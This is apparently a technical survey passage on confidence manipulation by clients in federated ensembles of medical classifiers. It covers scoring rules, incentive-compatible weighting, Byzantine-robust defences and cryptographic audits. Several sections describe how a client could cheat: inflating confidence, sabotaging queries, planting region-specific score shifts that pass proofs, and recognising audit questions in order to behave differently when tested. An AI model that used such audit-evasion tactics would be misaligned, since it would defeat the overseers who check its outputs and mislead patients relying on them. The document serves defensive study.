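ECE is not truthful even if the client must submit all its predictions before seeing any outcomes. Suppose the true probabilities for 1,000 queries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the server uses ten bins. A client that reports the true probabilities has an expected ECE of about 0.032 from chance alone. A client that always reports 0.5 gets about 0.010, because all 1,000 predictions share a bin and more of the noise averages out. In general, with n predictions in m bins, the honest client's error is of order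 √(m/n) and the constant client's is of order √(1/n) (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*).

Hartline and colleagues found a measure without this flaw, the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB). If r_t is the stated probability and y_t the outcome on query t, the server picks a boundary q at random between 0 and 1 and computes

[(Σ_{r_t < q} (r_t − y_t))² + (Σ_{r_t ≥ q} (r_t − y_t))²] / T²

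ATB is the average of this quantity over all values of q. Let p_t be the true probabilities and suppose the outcomes are independent. If r_t = p_t, each bin's sum has an expected value of zero, and its expected square is the sum of p_t(1 − p_t) over the queries in that bin. The two bins together give Σ p_t(1 − p_t) / T² wherever the boundary falls. False reports can move queries between bins without changing this total, but they can only add a squared bias to it, so honesty is optimal. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's term by the number of predictions in it, so crowding predictions into fewer bins can lower the expected error.

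With more than two classes, a client can also improve its score by naming a less likely class as its top class. Suppose a query's true class probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the server scores the top-class confidence with a squared error. An honest client has an expected error of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A client that names the second class instead and reports (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) has a lower expected error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty for classification errors, equal to the error rate divided by the number of queries.

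They also compared copies of one image network trained on different subsets of CIFAR-100. Increasing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between standard ECE and prediction quality, while their truthful measures kept the same overall trend. A server that bases its weights on standard ECE could therefore change which clients it favours just by changing the number of bins.

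Queries in a running ensemble arrive one after another, which makes exact truthfulness harder to achieve. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that no measure can be exactly truthful if it tends to zero for every calibrated forecaster and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. Their simplest example has n fair coin flips followed by n certain 1s. If every flip happens to give 0, a forecaster who honestly switches from 0.5 to 1 looks badly miscalibrated, while one who keeps forecasting 0.5 looks perfectly calibrated because half the outcomes are 1s.

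But the flips all give 0 with probability only 2^(−n), so this lie rarely helps. Haghtalab and colleagues had already designed a measure that scores a random subset of the rounds, so forecasters can't tell which past errors they need to offset. Under that measure, honesty comes within a constant factor of the best possible strategy. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance error and add a small multiple of the Brier score, which brings the factor exponentially close to 1 as the number of rounds grows.

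A truthful measure still gives a server little basis for setting weights. If exactly 80 of 100 queries are easy, the earlier client that reports 0.9 for both easy and hard queries has an expected ATB of 0.00064, the same as if it reported honestly. If easy and hard queries arrive at random in those proportions, blending them this way raises its expected ATB to 0.00090. Both figures shrink towards zero as queries accumulate, because the blended reports are calibrated. The expected Brier score, by contrast, stays at 0.064 for honest reports and 0.090 for blended ones, however many queries there are.

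### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is proper, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the true probability of outcome 1 is q and the client reports p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The client cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only if p = q. Honesty is therefore the unique best report. With several classes, the server adds up the squared differences for all the entries in the probability vector, and the same argument applies to each entry. (For two classes, this version gives twice the figures used here.)

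The term q(1 − q) keeps the Brier score from being a calibration measure. A client that correctly gives a fair coin a probability of 0.5 still scores 0.25, however many flips are scored. This is mostly an advantage for setting weights, which should favour clients that can tell cases apart. But the server should compare clients only on the same queries, or a hospital that answers only easy ones will look better than it is.

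The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the client gave to the true class. It is also proper, but it penalises extreme claims much more severely than the Brier score does. If q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected logarithmic score of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), a report of 0.9 scores 0.76, and one of 0.99 scores 1.39. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.21, 0.25 and 0.29. A client that claims certainty and is wrong once gets an infinite logarithmic score. This strongly deters inflated confidence, but one mislabelled biopsy could permanently ruin an honest client's score if its network rounds 0.9999999 up to 1.

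### What exaggeration costs in weight

A server can turn scores into weights using the *multiplicative weight update*. After each labelled query, it multiplies a client's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the client's loss on that query and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If η = 0.1 and ℓ is the Brier loss, a client that gave one of two classes a probability of 0.7 keeps 99.1% of its weight if that class is correct and 95.1% if the other is.

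A client's influence on a two-class query is its weight times the gap between the probabilities it reports for the two classes. If a client with an accuracy of 0.7 exaggerates its confidence, that gap widens immediately, but the client then loses weight faster than an honest client with the same model and starting weight. The last column of the table shows when these two effects cancel if both clients are right on exactly 70% of the queries.

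| Stated confidence | Expected Brier loss | Initial influence (honest = 1) | Labelled queries until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 1.0 | – |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.5 | about 325 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.0 | about 150 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 2.5 | about 90 |

Mild exaggeration is the hardest to deter because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the extra influence grows in proportion to it. A client that claims 0.8 instead of 0.7 gains 50% more influence but adds only 0.01 per query to its average penalty. After 100 queries, it still has a better score than the honest client about 11% of the time.

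A higher learning rate makes the penalty take effect sooner. If η = 0.5, a client that claims certainty loses its advantage after about ten queries. But at this rate, an honest client that reports 0.7 loses almost a quarter of its weight every time it is wrong, so a short run of bad luck could leave a good hospital with little influence.

### Clients that compete for weight

The table describes a client that wants influence on the current query. Most of the theory instead considers clients that want as much future weight as possible. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who report whatever maximises their expected weight after the next update. They show that the experts report honestly if and only if the factor that multiplies their weight is a proper scoring rule (here, higher scores are better).

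The multiplicative update meets this condition with Brier loss but not with absolute loss, |p − y|. Under absolute loss, an expert who believes q and reports p expects its weight to be multiplied by a factor that changes with p at the constant rate η(2q − 1), so its best report is always 0 or 1. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's example, one expert believes 0.49 and the other believes 1. Their average belief is about 0.75, but the reports that maximise their expected weights are 0 and 1, which give the server a tie.

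Bayesian model averaging has the same weakness. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the true outcome, which for two classes is one minus the absolute loss. A client maximising its expected weight before the server rescales the weights would therefore always claim certainty.

A proper rule also removes one reason to collude. A group's expected total weight is the sum of its members' expected weights, so that total is highest when each member is honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that economic mechanisms rarely have this property. The argument applies only to groups that want weight, not to those that want a particular answer.

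Their model also assumes that experts care about their weight before rescaling, but in an ensemble a client's share of the total weight matters instead. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that competing for shares again gives experts a reason to lie, even under Brier loss. In their example, one expert believes outcome 1 has probability 0.5, and all the others report 0. If the outcome is 1, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps gives it a larger share. It therefore does best by reporting slightly more than 0.5.

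The effect can be very small. With three experts and η = 0.5, the best report is about 0.535, and it raises the expert's expected share from 38.55% to 38.57%. Freeman and colleagues remove even this temptation with the *Weighted-Score Update*, which changes each share π according to

new π = π × (1 − η(ℓ − L))

where L is the average loss of all the experts, weighted by their shares. The shares still sum to one after the update, so no rescaling is necessary. The expert's own loss appears both in ℓ and, multiplied by π, in L. Its overall effect on the new share is −ηπ(1 − π)ℓ, and the expert cannot influence anything else in the formula. To maximise its expected share, it must minimise its expected loss, and under a proper score that means being honest. As *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) points out, the same argument works for any update that is linear in the loss.

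Encouraging honesty reduces the server's accuracy only slightly. Over T queries with K experts, the method's total loss exceeds that of the best single expert by at most 2√(T ln K). For 17 clients and 10,000 queries, that is at most 0.034 per query. The bound also applies if the server averages the predictions, as a federated ensemble does, instead of picking one expert at random.

Freeman and colleagues tested the Weighted-Score Update on forecasts of American football games from a public competition on the website FiveThirtyEight. They sampled groups from the 302 people who had predicted all 267 games of the 2018–19 season. The Weighted-Score Update performed almost identically to the multiplicative update. Hedge, another standard algorithm, did better than both but does not guarantee honesty. The forecasters had made their predictions without knowing about any of these algorithms, so the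 test measured how much accuracy is lost by using the Weighted-Score Update, not how much lying it prevents.

The Weighted-Score Update guarantees honesty only if experts care only about their share on the next query. An expert who looks further ahead can sometimes gain by lying, although the gains were negligible in the examples that Freeman and colleagues constructed. They also proposed ELF-X, which is truthful for forward-looking experts, but couldn't prove that its accuracy approaches that of the best expert. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents a related lottery that has both properties.

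In this method, the server draws one expert at random for each past query and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is its loss on that query. The expert with the fewest points makes the next prediction, and the server redraws all the points before each prediction. Over T queries with N experts, the extra loss is at most of order √(TN) log T, so the average per query tends to zero. Honesty is each expert's best strategy for every future round, as long as it believes that the queries are independent. Hospitals may have good reason to doubt this, because a model that misreads one unusual scan will probably misread the next one like it.

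### Honest clients with poor scores

A penalty on ECE is especially hard on clients with few scored predictions. In the earlier example with ten bins, the honest client had an expected ECE of 0.032 after 1,000 queries, but it would be about 0.1 after 100. A hospital that joined late or was sometimes absent would look three times as badly calibrated as a regular one with an equally good model. The average Brier score is noisier after 100 queries than after 1,000, but its expected value is the same.

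Label skew causes miscalibration that more data won't fix. In the earlier example, disease a is nine times as common as disease b at the hospital, so the hospital gives an ambiguous image a probability of 0.9 for disease a. If the server's queries come from a population where the two diseases are equally common, the hospital is right on only half of the ambiguous images, so on those images its ECE is 0.4 and its Brier score is 0.41. A client that reported 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25.

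A dishonest client that knew the correct probability was 0.5 and claimed 0.9 would send the same predictions as the honest hospital and get the same scores, so no scoring rule can distinguish the two. The scores therefore don't justify expelling the hospital for cheating, even if lowering its weight makes the ensemble more accurate.

If the server knows how common each disease is at the hospital and among the queries, it can correct the prediction. It divides the hospital's 0.9 and 0.1 by the local frequencies, which are in the ratio 9 to 1, and rescales to get 0.5 and 0.5. But the local frequencies usually come from the hospital, so the correction again depends on self-reported figures.

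### Clients that do not care about their score

All these results about honest reporting assume that clients want a good score or more weight, but a saboteur may be willing to give these up. The Brier loss on a two-class query also cannot exceed 1, so under the multiplicative update even the worst possible prediction reduces a client's weight by at most a fraction η.

For example, suppose three clients have equal weights, one of them is a saboteur, and the learning rate is 0.1. With a third of the total weight, the saboteur can overturn any margin below 0.5. It puts all its probability on the wrong class, and the server changes a patient's diagnosis. Even if the other two clients lose no weight on that query, the saboteur's share falls only from 33.3% to 31.0%, which can still overturn any margin below 0.45. If biopsy results take several weeks, it can repeat the attack on every patient until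 they arrive without losing any weight.

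## How can the server check a client's confidence for itself?

A server that waits for biopsy results detects an attack only after it has affected patients. The server can act sooner if it *audits* the clients, which means testing them on inputs it chooses, ideally ones with known correct answers.

An audit proves more when the server runs the model itself. In federated training, the server receives models or gradients and can run the test without revealing the questions. But the server in a federated ensemble has to send each question to the client, which may answer honestly and then cheat on ordinary queries. Most published checks come from federated training, and several are much less useful in an ensemble.

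### Trusted examples with known answers

*Defending Byzantine attacks in ensemble federated learning* (2023) describes FLPhish, a defence for ensembles whose clients run different networks. The server looks for corrupt clients by testing them on inputs it has chosen, then uses Bayesian inference to turn the results into a reputation for each client. (In the simplest Bayesian scheme, a client that passes s of n tests gets a score of (s + 1)/(n + 2), so 18 passes out of 20 give 0.86.) FLPhish reportedly did better than competing defences in experiments that varied the fraction of attackers and the imbalance between the clients' data.

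Mild exaggeration is harder to catch than sabotage. Suppose a client is right on 70% of two-class queries but always claims a confidence of 0.8. If its claim were true, it would get about 80 of 100 audit questions right. A server that flags every client with fewer than 72 correct answers would catch this one about 62% of the time. It would also wrongly flag about 2% of honest clients that are right 80% of the time, so with 17 of them, the chance of flagging at least one is 29%. If the exaggerating client claimed 0.9 instead, a test with the same false-alarm rate would catch it more than 99% of the time.

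In federated training, the server can use its trusted examples more directly. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, weight each client's gradient by how much it improves the shared model on a small trusted dataset. Let f be the loss on that dataset (the "trial loss"), x the current parameters, g_i the gradient from client i and γ the step size. In each round, the server computes

θ_i = f(x) − f(x − γg_i)

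which is the amount by which the trial loss would fall if the server followed client i alone. It then updates the client's weight:

new ω_i = (1 − β) × old ω_i + β × max(θ_i, 0) / Σ_j max(θ_j, 0)

The constant β determines how quickly the weights change. An honest gradient computed from a few examples sometimes raises the loss by chance, so the update includes the old weight to keep one bad round from drastically lowering a client's weight. On its own, this would also let a client with a good record keep its influence while attacking, so the server ignores any gradient that would raise the trial loss in the current round, whatever the client's weight.

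Suppose three clients each start with a weight of one third, β is 0.5, and their gradients would change the trial loss by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.05. Their new weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17, but the server uses only the first two gradients.

Many defences need an honest majority because they compare clients with each other. Bant compares each client with the trial data instead, so it needs only one honest participant, and Molodtsov and colleagues count the server as a participant. Corrupt clients still slow training. In the bound for convex losses, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to n/G, where n is the number of clients and G is the number of honest ones. The bound also contains two error terms that further training does not remove. One depends on how much the honest clients' data differ, and the other shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trial examples.

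Molodtsov and colleagues tested the method on electrocardiograms from five hospitals with 10,000 to 20,000 records each. The trial data were 100 recordings from PTB-XL, a public dataset from outside the five hospitals. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The score combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its highest value is 1.

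| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 corrupt | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Reversed average, 4 of 5 | "A Little Is Enough", 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.811 | 0.041 | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.123 |
| FLTrust | 0.800 | 0.753 | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| Bant | 0.830 | 0.777 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.770 |
| AutoBant | 0.781 | 0.276 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.585 |
| SimBant | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.783 | 0.705 |

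In the "reversed average" attack, corrupt clients send the honest clients' average gradient multiplied by −0.5. The "A Little Is Enough" attack keeps the corrupt gradients close to the others so that they don't stand out. FLTrust, an earlier method, also relies on trusted data, but it scores each client by whether its update points in the same direction as the server's own.

AutoBant searches for the combination of weights that minimises the trial loss. It has better theoretical guarantees than Bant but did worse under most attacks. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute the worse results partly to its search procedure, which always leaves corrupt clients a small weight.

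SimBant is the closest to an ensemble because it compares predictions. The server takes one step along each client's gradient, runs the resulting model on the trial data, and compares its raw outputs with those of a model that took a step along the server's own gradient. The more similar the outputs are, the more weight the client gets. In an ensemble, a server could likewise compare clients' predictions with those of its own model, but a client with a much better model than the server's would then lose weight for disagreeing.

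A server could also give an ensemble's clients the trial examples and weight each client by its Brier score. This would measure confidence as well as accuracy, but it would give up one of Bant's main strengths, which is that clients never see the trial data. PTB-XL is public, which does no harm in Bant, but in an ensemble a dishonest hospital could look up each recording and copy the published diagnosis.

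### Confidence on data the server specifies

Some defences use a submitted model's confidence to judge whether someone has tampered with it. Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* that most attacks push a model away from its previous state and lower its confidence in its predictions. In their method, each client calculates a confidence score for every example in its dataset and uploads the average along with its model. The server rescales these averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, sorts the clients into two clusters, and discards the cluster with the lower scores. It weights the remaining clients partly by confidence.

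In tests with 50 clients on CIFAR-10, the method was 69% to 70% accurate with a quarter of the clients corrupt, about 64% to 65% with half, and 56% to 58% with three quarters. Three of the four attacks altered the model updates directly. With three quarters of the clients corrupt, these attacks reduced accuracy to below 18% under plain averaging, and no competing defence did better than about 20%. The fourth attack, in which clients shuffled their training labels, was much less harmful.

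But each client reports its own score. Li and colleagues calculated the attackers' scores truthfully from their corrupted models and did not test false ones. The clustering makes a false score very effective. Under their formula, an example on which the model guesses uniformly scores 1, and no example can score more than e, or about 2.72. Suppose nine honest clients have average scores between 1.1 and 1.3, and a liar claims 2.72. After rescaling, the honest scores lie between 0 and 0.12, and the liar's is 1. The liar is then alone in the upper cluster, so the server discards all nine honest clients.

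Even if no client lies, the one with the lowest score ends up in the lower cluster, so the server always discards at least one client. The formula for combining the surviving models also counts dataset size twice, so a client that claims ten times as much data as it has gets a hundred times the weight, unless the server can check the claim.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the server measure confidence itself. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. Attackers usually exploit this for *membership inference*, working out whether a given example was in a model's training data. FedGuard gives every client the same small batch, which the client must train on along with its private data. An honest client's model should then be very confident on the batch, whereas poisoning tends to reduce that confidence.

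The server prepares the test before training starts. It makes 100 copies of the batch so that models learn it thoroughly, and trains 100 "shadow models" on the result, some honestly and some with known attacks. It picks one honest shadow model as a reference. For each of the others, it measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the reference's, both over all classes and for the correct class alone. A standard classifier learns from these two numbers to separate honest models from poisoned ones. During training, the server runs every submitted model on the batch and keeps only those the classifier accepts. If the classifier rejects them all, the server keeps the one closest to the reference.

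Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard with 30 clients, up to 27 of them corrupt, and seven attacks running at once. The corrupt clients flipped labels, planted hidden triggers, flipped bits, added noise, or reversed, randomised or shrank their parameters. With 90% of clients corrupt and very uneven data, FedGuard's accuracy was 92.9% on handwritten digits, 84.3% on pictures of clothing and 87.3% on traffic signs, compared with 97.3%, 85.9% and 99.2% for plain averaging without any attack. An older rule that discards the updates with the highest loss on clean data reached 86.7% on traffic signs but only about 10% on the other two datasets.

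In a smaller test on the digits, seven of eight clients were corrupt, each using a different attack. FedGuard rejected all seven in all ten rounds, and accuracy was 84.8%. This accuracy is hard to reconcile with the description of the data. Jiang and colleagues simulated label skew by dividing the images with a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter was 0.01. With eight clients, this usually gives nearly all the images of a digit to a single client, so the one honest client should have had plenty of examples of only one or two digits. The shared batch contained 0.01% of the dataset, or about seven images, so it could not cover all ten digits. A model built from this client alone should have done much worse on the full test set, so the actual division of the data may have been less extreme.

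Under FedGuard, every client also knows which examples will be used for the test, so an attacker could train normally on that batch and corrupt its model only for other inputs. The most similar attack in the experiments is the hidden trigger, which usually leaves a model's answers to ordinary images intact. FedGuard rejected it every time in the eight-client experiment, but Jiang and colleagues do not describe an attacker that tried to pass the test. In a federated ensemble, a client could easily pass because it has the batch and its labels and could send the right answers with high confidence.

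The distinction between reported and measured confidence also applies to ensembles of language models. A model's written statement that it is 90% sure is a self-report. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, may give a better estimate, but in a federated ensemble only the client has access to those activations, so the client would have to run the probe and report the result, which is another self-report. The server can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but a dishonest client can recognise the repeated question and give the same answer each time.

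### Comparing clients with each other

A server without trusted examples can still compare the clients' calibration figures. Researchers have developed this approach most fully for *conformal prediction*, a method that produces a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Calibration uses labelled cases that the model did not train on. Each case gets a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class, so a high score means the model did badly on that case. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold q is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set includes every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.75, the earlier prediction of 0.54 for "harmless mole", 0.30 for "melanoma" and 0.16 for "other" gives a set with the first two. As long as the new case comes from the same population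 as the calibration cases, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be larger.

In the federated version, the clients share one model, calculate scores on their own cases and send summaries to the server, which estimates q from the pooled scores. A client can inflate the model's confidence by reporting that all its scores were 0. This lowers q and makes the sets too small. If a fraction m of the pooled scores are false zeros, the share of honest cases with scores below the threshold falls from 0.9 to

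(0.9 − m) / (1 − m)

Coverage should therefore fall to 87.5% with 20% false scores and to about 83% with 40%. Experiments agree closely with this calculation. *PRISM-FCP* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) reported 87.5% coverage with 20% corrupt clients. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported 80.5% to 83.7% on five datasets with 40% corrupt clients.

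Feigned doubt does more damage. If more than a tenth of the scores are falsely set to the maximum, the 90% threshold falls among the false scores, and the server has to include almost every answer. In Kang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, every set contained all ten classes. The coverage was 100%, but the sets were useless. (The two papers use the name "coverage attack" for opposite things, the first for exaggerated scores and the second for the attack that reduces coverage.)

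Kang and colleagues' defence, Rob-FCP, looks for clients whose scores have an unusual distribution. Each client divides the range of possible scores into bins and reports the fraction of its scores in each bin. The server treats each client's fractions as a vector and measures the distance between every pair of vectors. A client's "maliciousness score" is its average distance to its K_b − 1 nearest neighbours, where K_b is the number of honest clients the server expects. The server keeps the K_b clients with the lowest maliciousness scores and calculates the threshold using only those clients.

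This defence requires an honest majority. With six honest clients and four colluding ones, the server looks at each client's five nearest neighbours. A colluder has only three allies, so at least two of its five neighbours are honest. If its false vector is far from theirs, its score is high. The defence also assumes that the server knows how many cases each client has, so a client can't gain influence by exaggerating that number.

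Kang and colleagues measured coverage between 89% and 93% with 40% of clients corrupt in all their main tests, which included both kinds of false score and random noise. Coverage also stayed between 89% and 92% when they varied the label skew. On CIFAR-10, when the corrupt clients feigned doubt, the prediction sets shrank from ten classes to 2.4. A dishonest client can avoid exclusion by imitating an honest one, but Kang and colleagues argue that it then has only a limited effect on the threshold.

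They also prove a lower bound on coverage. Leaving out a small error from the use of summaries, it has the form

coverage ≥ 1 − α − P − N_m σ / (n_b (1 − τ))

where α is the permitted error rate, N_m is the number of cases held by corrupt clients, n_b is the smallest number held by any honest client, and τ is the ratio of corrupt to honest clients. σ is the largest distance between the expected vectors of two honest clients, so it measures how much honest clients differ. P allows for chance variation and shrinks as the clients collect more cases.

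Kang and colleagues write that coverage approaches the target as the honest clients' samples grow. But the last term shrinks toward zero only if the corrupt clients' samples do not grow too. With six honest and four corrupt clients of equal size, the term equals 12σ however many cases each client has. A difference between honest clients of only σ = 0.01 would allow coverage to fall by 12 percentage points.

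Lari and colleagues state a similar bound for PRISM-FCP, but it guarantees nothing in their experiments. With their settings (100 bins, 1,000 calibration cases per client and 20 corrupt clients out of 100), the bound's allowance for chance variation is about 12 at a 95% probability, but coverage can't fall by more than 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 would take more than 50 million cases per client. The measured coverage is therefore much better evidence for these methods than the bounds.

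PRISM-FCP uses nearly the same filter as Rob-FCP, except that it scores clients by their distance from their farthest neighbours. It also protects the training stage. In each round, a client sends only a random selection of M of the model's D parameters, which cuts the expected squared size of any noise an attacker adds to M/D of its full value. The theory covers only linear regression and attackers that add random noise without adapting to the selection.

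Lari and colleagues tested the method on predicting the temperature at which materials become superconducting, so each prediction is a range of temperatures instead of a set of classes. When 20% of clients overstated their uncertainty, the unprotected method gave ranges 365 kelvin wide on average. Rob-FCP reduced this to 74 kelvin, and PRISM-FCP, with clients sending a quarter of the parameters, reduced it to 64 kelvin. Both had 90% coverage. The filter was enough to restore coverage, and partial sharing narrowed the ranges because the trained model was more accurate.

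When the server did not know how many clients were corrupt, Lari and colleagues had it flag clients whose vectors were unusually far from the median. In their synthetic experiments, this caught all 20 attackers and wrongly flagged about one honest client on average. Attackers that added only a little noise to their scores were harder to detect, but they probably did less harm.

These filters would work less well on a federated ensemble, where even honest clients' vectors would differ because the clients run different models. A hospital with an unusual network or unusual patients could look like an attacker. If the server allows for more variation, dishonest clients can exaggerate more without being detected.

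### What a cryptographic proof can show

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A hospital in *ChainLearn* could use one to prove its calibration error without sharing its model.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents such a proof for nearly the opposite of confidence inflation. In its example, a bank wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them, so it trains its model to be unsure about them and then says their cases need further review. The training method, called Mirage, uses the normal loss for everyone else. For the targeted group, it pulls the predictions towards nearly equal probabilities, with a slight preference for the correct answer. With two classes and a preference of 0.1, the target is 0.55 for the correct class and 0.45 for the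 other. The model becomes badly underconfident about this group, but its answers stay accurate, so an accuracy test would miss the manipulation.

To detect this, an auditor supplies a reference dataset with known answers. The bank fixes its model's parameters cryptographically, so it can't change them later without being caught, and runs the model on the reference data. It then proves that it calculated the predictions correctly and that the resulting ECE is below a public limit. The auditor learns whether the model passed but not its parameters. The same proof could detect inflated confidence, which also raises ECE.

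In a federated ensemble, this would stop a hospital from inventing its ECE. But even if the ECE were measured truthfully, a model that always reports the base rate could still pass, and the *ChainLearn* formula would still reward sharpened predictions.

The proof also covers only the reference data. Rabanser and colleagues show that for any feed-forward network, one can build a second network that behaves identically except when certain input features fall within chosen ranges. Within those ranges, it adds a fixed amount to any of the raw class scores. If a two-class model gives melanoma a probability of 0.6, adding 2.5 to its raw score for melanoma raises this to about 0.95. The hospital can still prove that it ran the altered network correctly. A proof of honest training would rule this out, but existing methods are feasible only for simple models.

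The reference data therefore have to include cases from the altered region, and even that may not be enough. Suppose the region contains 2% of the cases, and the model is perfectly calibrated elsewhere. If its confidence in the region is 0.95 but it is right only 60% of the time, its ECE is at most 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007. An auditor with a limit of 0.05 would pass the model. Checking important groups of patients separately would help, but each group would need enough cases for a reliable estimate.

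The hospital could also pass the server's check with one model and answer queries with another. To prevent this, the server would have to require a proof with every answer that it came from the model that passed. A single model could still behave differently on different inputs.

### Can the client tell when it is being tested?

If a client can recognise audit questions, auditing is worse than not auditing at all. For example, suppose three clients in a two-class ensemble start with equal weights, and the server updates the weights after each audit question using the Brier loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Two honest clients claim a confidence of 0.8 and are right 80% of the time. The third recognises the questions, looks up the answers and reports them with complete certainty. After 100 questions, the dishonest client still has its full starting weight, while each honest client has 19% of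 its own. The dishonest client now holds 72% of the total weight, enough to decide every ordinary query by itself.

A client can recognise an audit question in many ways. The question may come from a public dataset, as in the Bant experiments, or have a different resolution from the images that clinics normally send. A client can also record past queries and notice when the server repeats one. Colluding clients can compare the queries they receive, so a question that the server sends to only one of them will stand out.

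A server can avoid most of these problems by drawing audits from its ordinary queries. It could pick 5% of new cases at random, have a panel of specialists diagnose them immediately, and send them to all the clients in the usual way. The clients could not tell these cases from the rest as long as the panel's work stayed secret. But specialists' time is expensive, and they may not be able to settle some diagnoses without a biopsy. Scoring each query when its biopsy result arrives is cheaper and makes every query a possible audit, but the server has to wait for the results.

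Random audits work well against a client that exaggerates all the time, because the audited cases are a fair sample of its behaviour. A client that cheats only on certain patients is harder to catch. If those patients make up 1% of cases, the server needs 299 audits for a 95% chance of testing the client on at least one of them. Even then, one wrong answer would prove little, because honest clients also make mistakes.

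Even perfectly disguised audits offer little protection against a client that rarely sabotages queries. If the server audits 5% of queries, a client that sabotages 20 of them has a 36% chance of escaping audit every time, and one that sabotages a single query has a 95% chance.

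## How much protection does limiting each client's influence give?

A client that sabotages very few queries will usually do its damage before an audit catches it. The server can still limit that damage by keeping every client's influence on any single answer small. It doesn't have to judge who is honest, although most of these limits depend on assuming that at most f clients are corrupt.

The simplest limit is to give every client the same weight. Clients then gain nothing from what they report about themselves, and 4 colluding clients out of 17 can overturn only margins below 0.31. Equal weighting loses the accuracy that good weights would have added, which was about 18 percentage points under strong label skew in the experiments of Kovalchuk and colleagues.

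Asking clients for probabilities instead of raw scores also limits their influence, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Dhasade and colleagues tested CoPur, an earlier defence that uses raw scores. When a corrupt client inverted its scores and multiplied them by 16, CoPur's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to the level of guessing.

### Trimming and medians

To compute the *coordinate-wise trimmed mean*, the server sorts the n probabilities for each class, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the remaining n − 2f.

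Suppose five clients with equal weights classify a skin lesion, and client E inflates its confidence:

| Client | Harmless mole | Melanoma | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| E, honest | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| E, inflated | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If E is honest, the plain average is (0.46, 0.42, 0.12) and the answer is "mole". If E sends the inflated vector, the average becomes (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) and the answer changes to "melanoma".

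With f = 1, the trimmed mean for "mole" drops E's 0 and A's 0.6 and averages 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.47. For "melanoma" it drops E's 1 and one of the two 0.3s and averages 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives 0.40. "Other" gets 0.10, and the answer is still "mole". (The three values add up to 0.97, but this doesn't affect which is largest.)

E gained nothing by exaggerating. Its honest vector already had the lowest value for "mole" and the highest for "melanoma", so the server would have dropped those values anyway and the trimmed mean would have been the same.

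A client with moderate views can do more harm. Suppose E is honest and B sends (0, 1, 0) instead. The server drops B's extreme values, but they still affect which honest values it keeps. It also drops A's 0.6 for "mole" and a 0.3 for "melanoma". The remaining values average 0.40 for "mole" and 0.47 for "melanoma", so the answer changes.

The trimmed mean for a class always lies between the average of the n − 2f lowest honest values and the average of the n − 2f highest, so corrupt clients can move it far only if the honest clients disagree.

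The *coordinate-wise median* keeps only the middle value for each class. In this example, it gives the same answers as the trimmed mean, so it protects against E's exaggeration but not B's lie.

Both rules also discard honest predictions, which does more harm when labels are skewed across clients. If only one of five hospitals has seen a disease, its confident diagnosis is the highest value for that class, so the trimmed mean drops it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kovalchuk and colleagues where only about four of the 20 clients had examples of each class, dropping the four highest values could remove every informed prediction for the correct class.

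In Dhasade and colleagues' attack-free results on CIFAR-100, the trimmed mean and the median lost more accuracy relative to the plain average when the data was split more unevenly. With the least uneven of three splits, the plain average was 81.4% accurate, the trimmed mean 80.1% and the median 77.6%. With the most uneven split, the figures were 77.9%, 74.0% and 65.0%.

### Capping the weights that clients report

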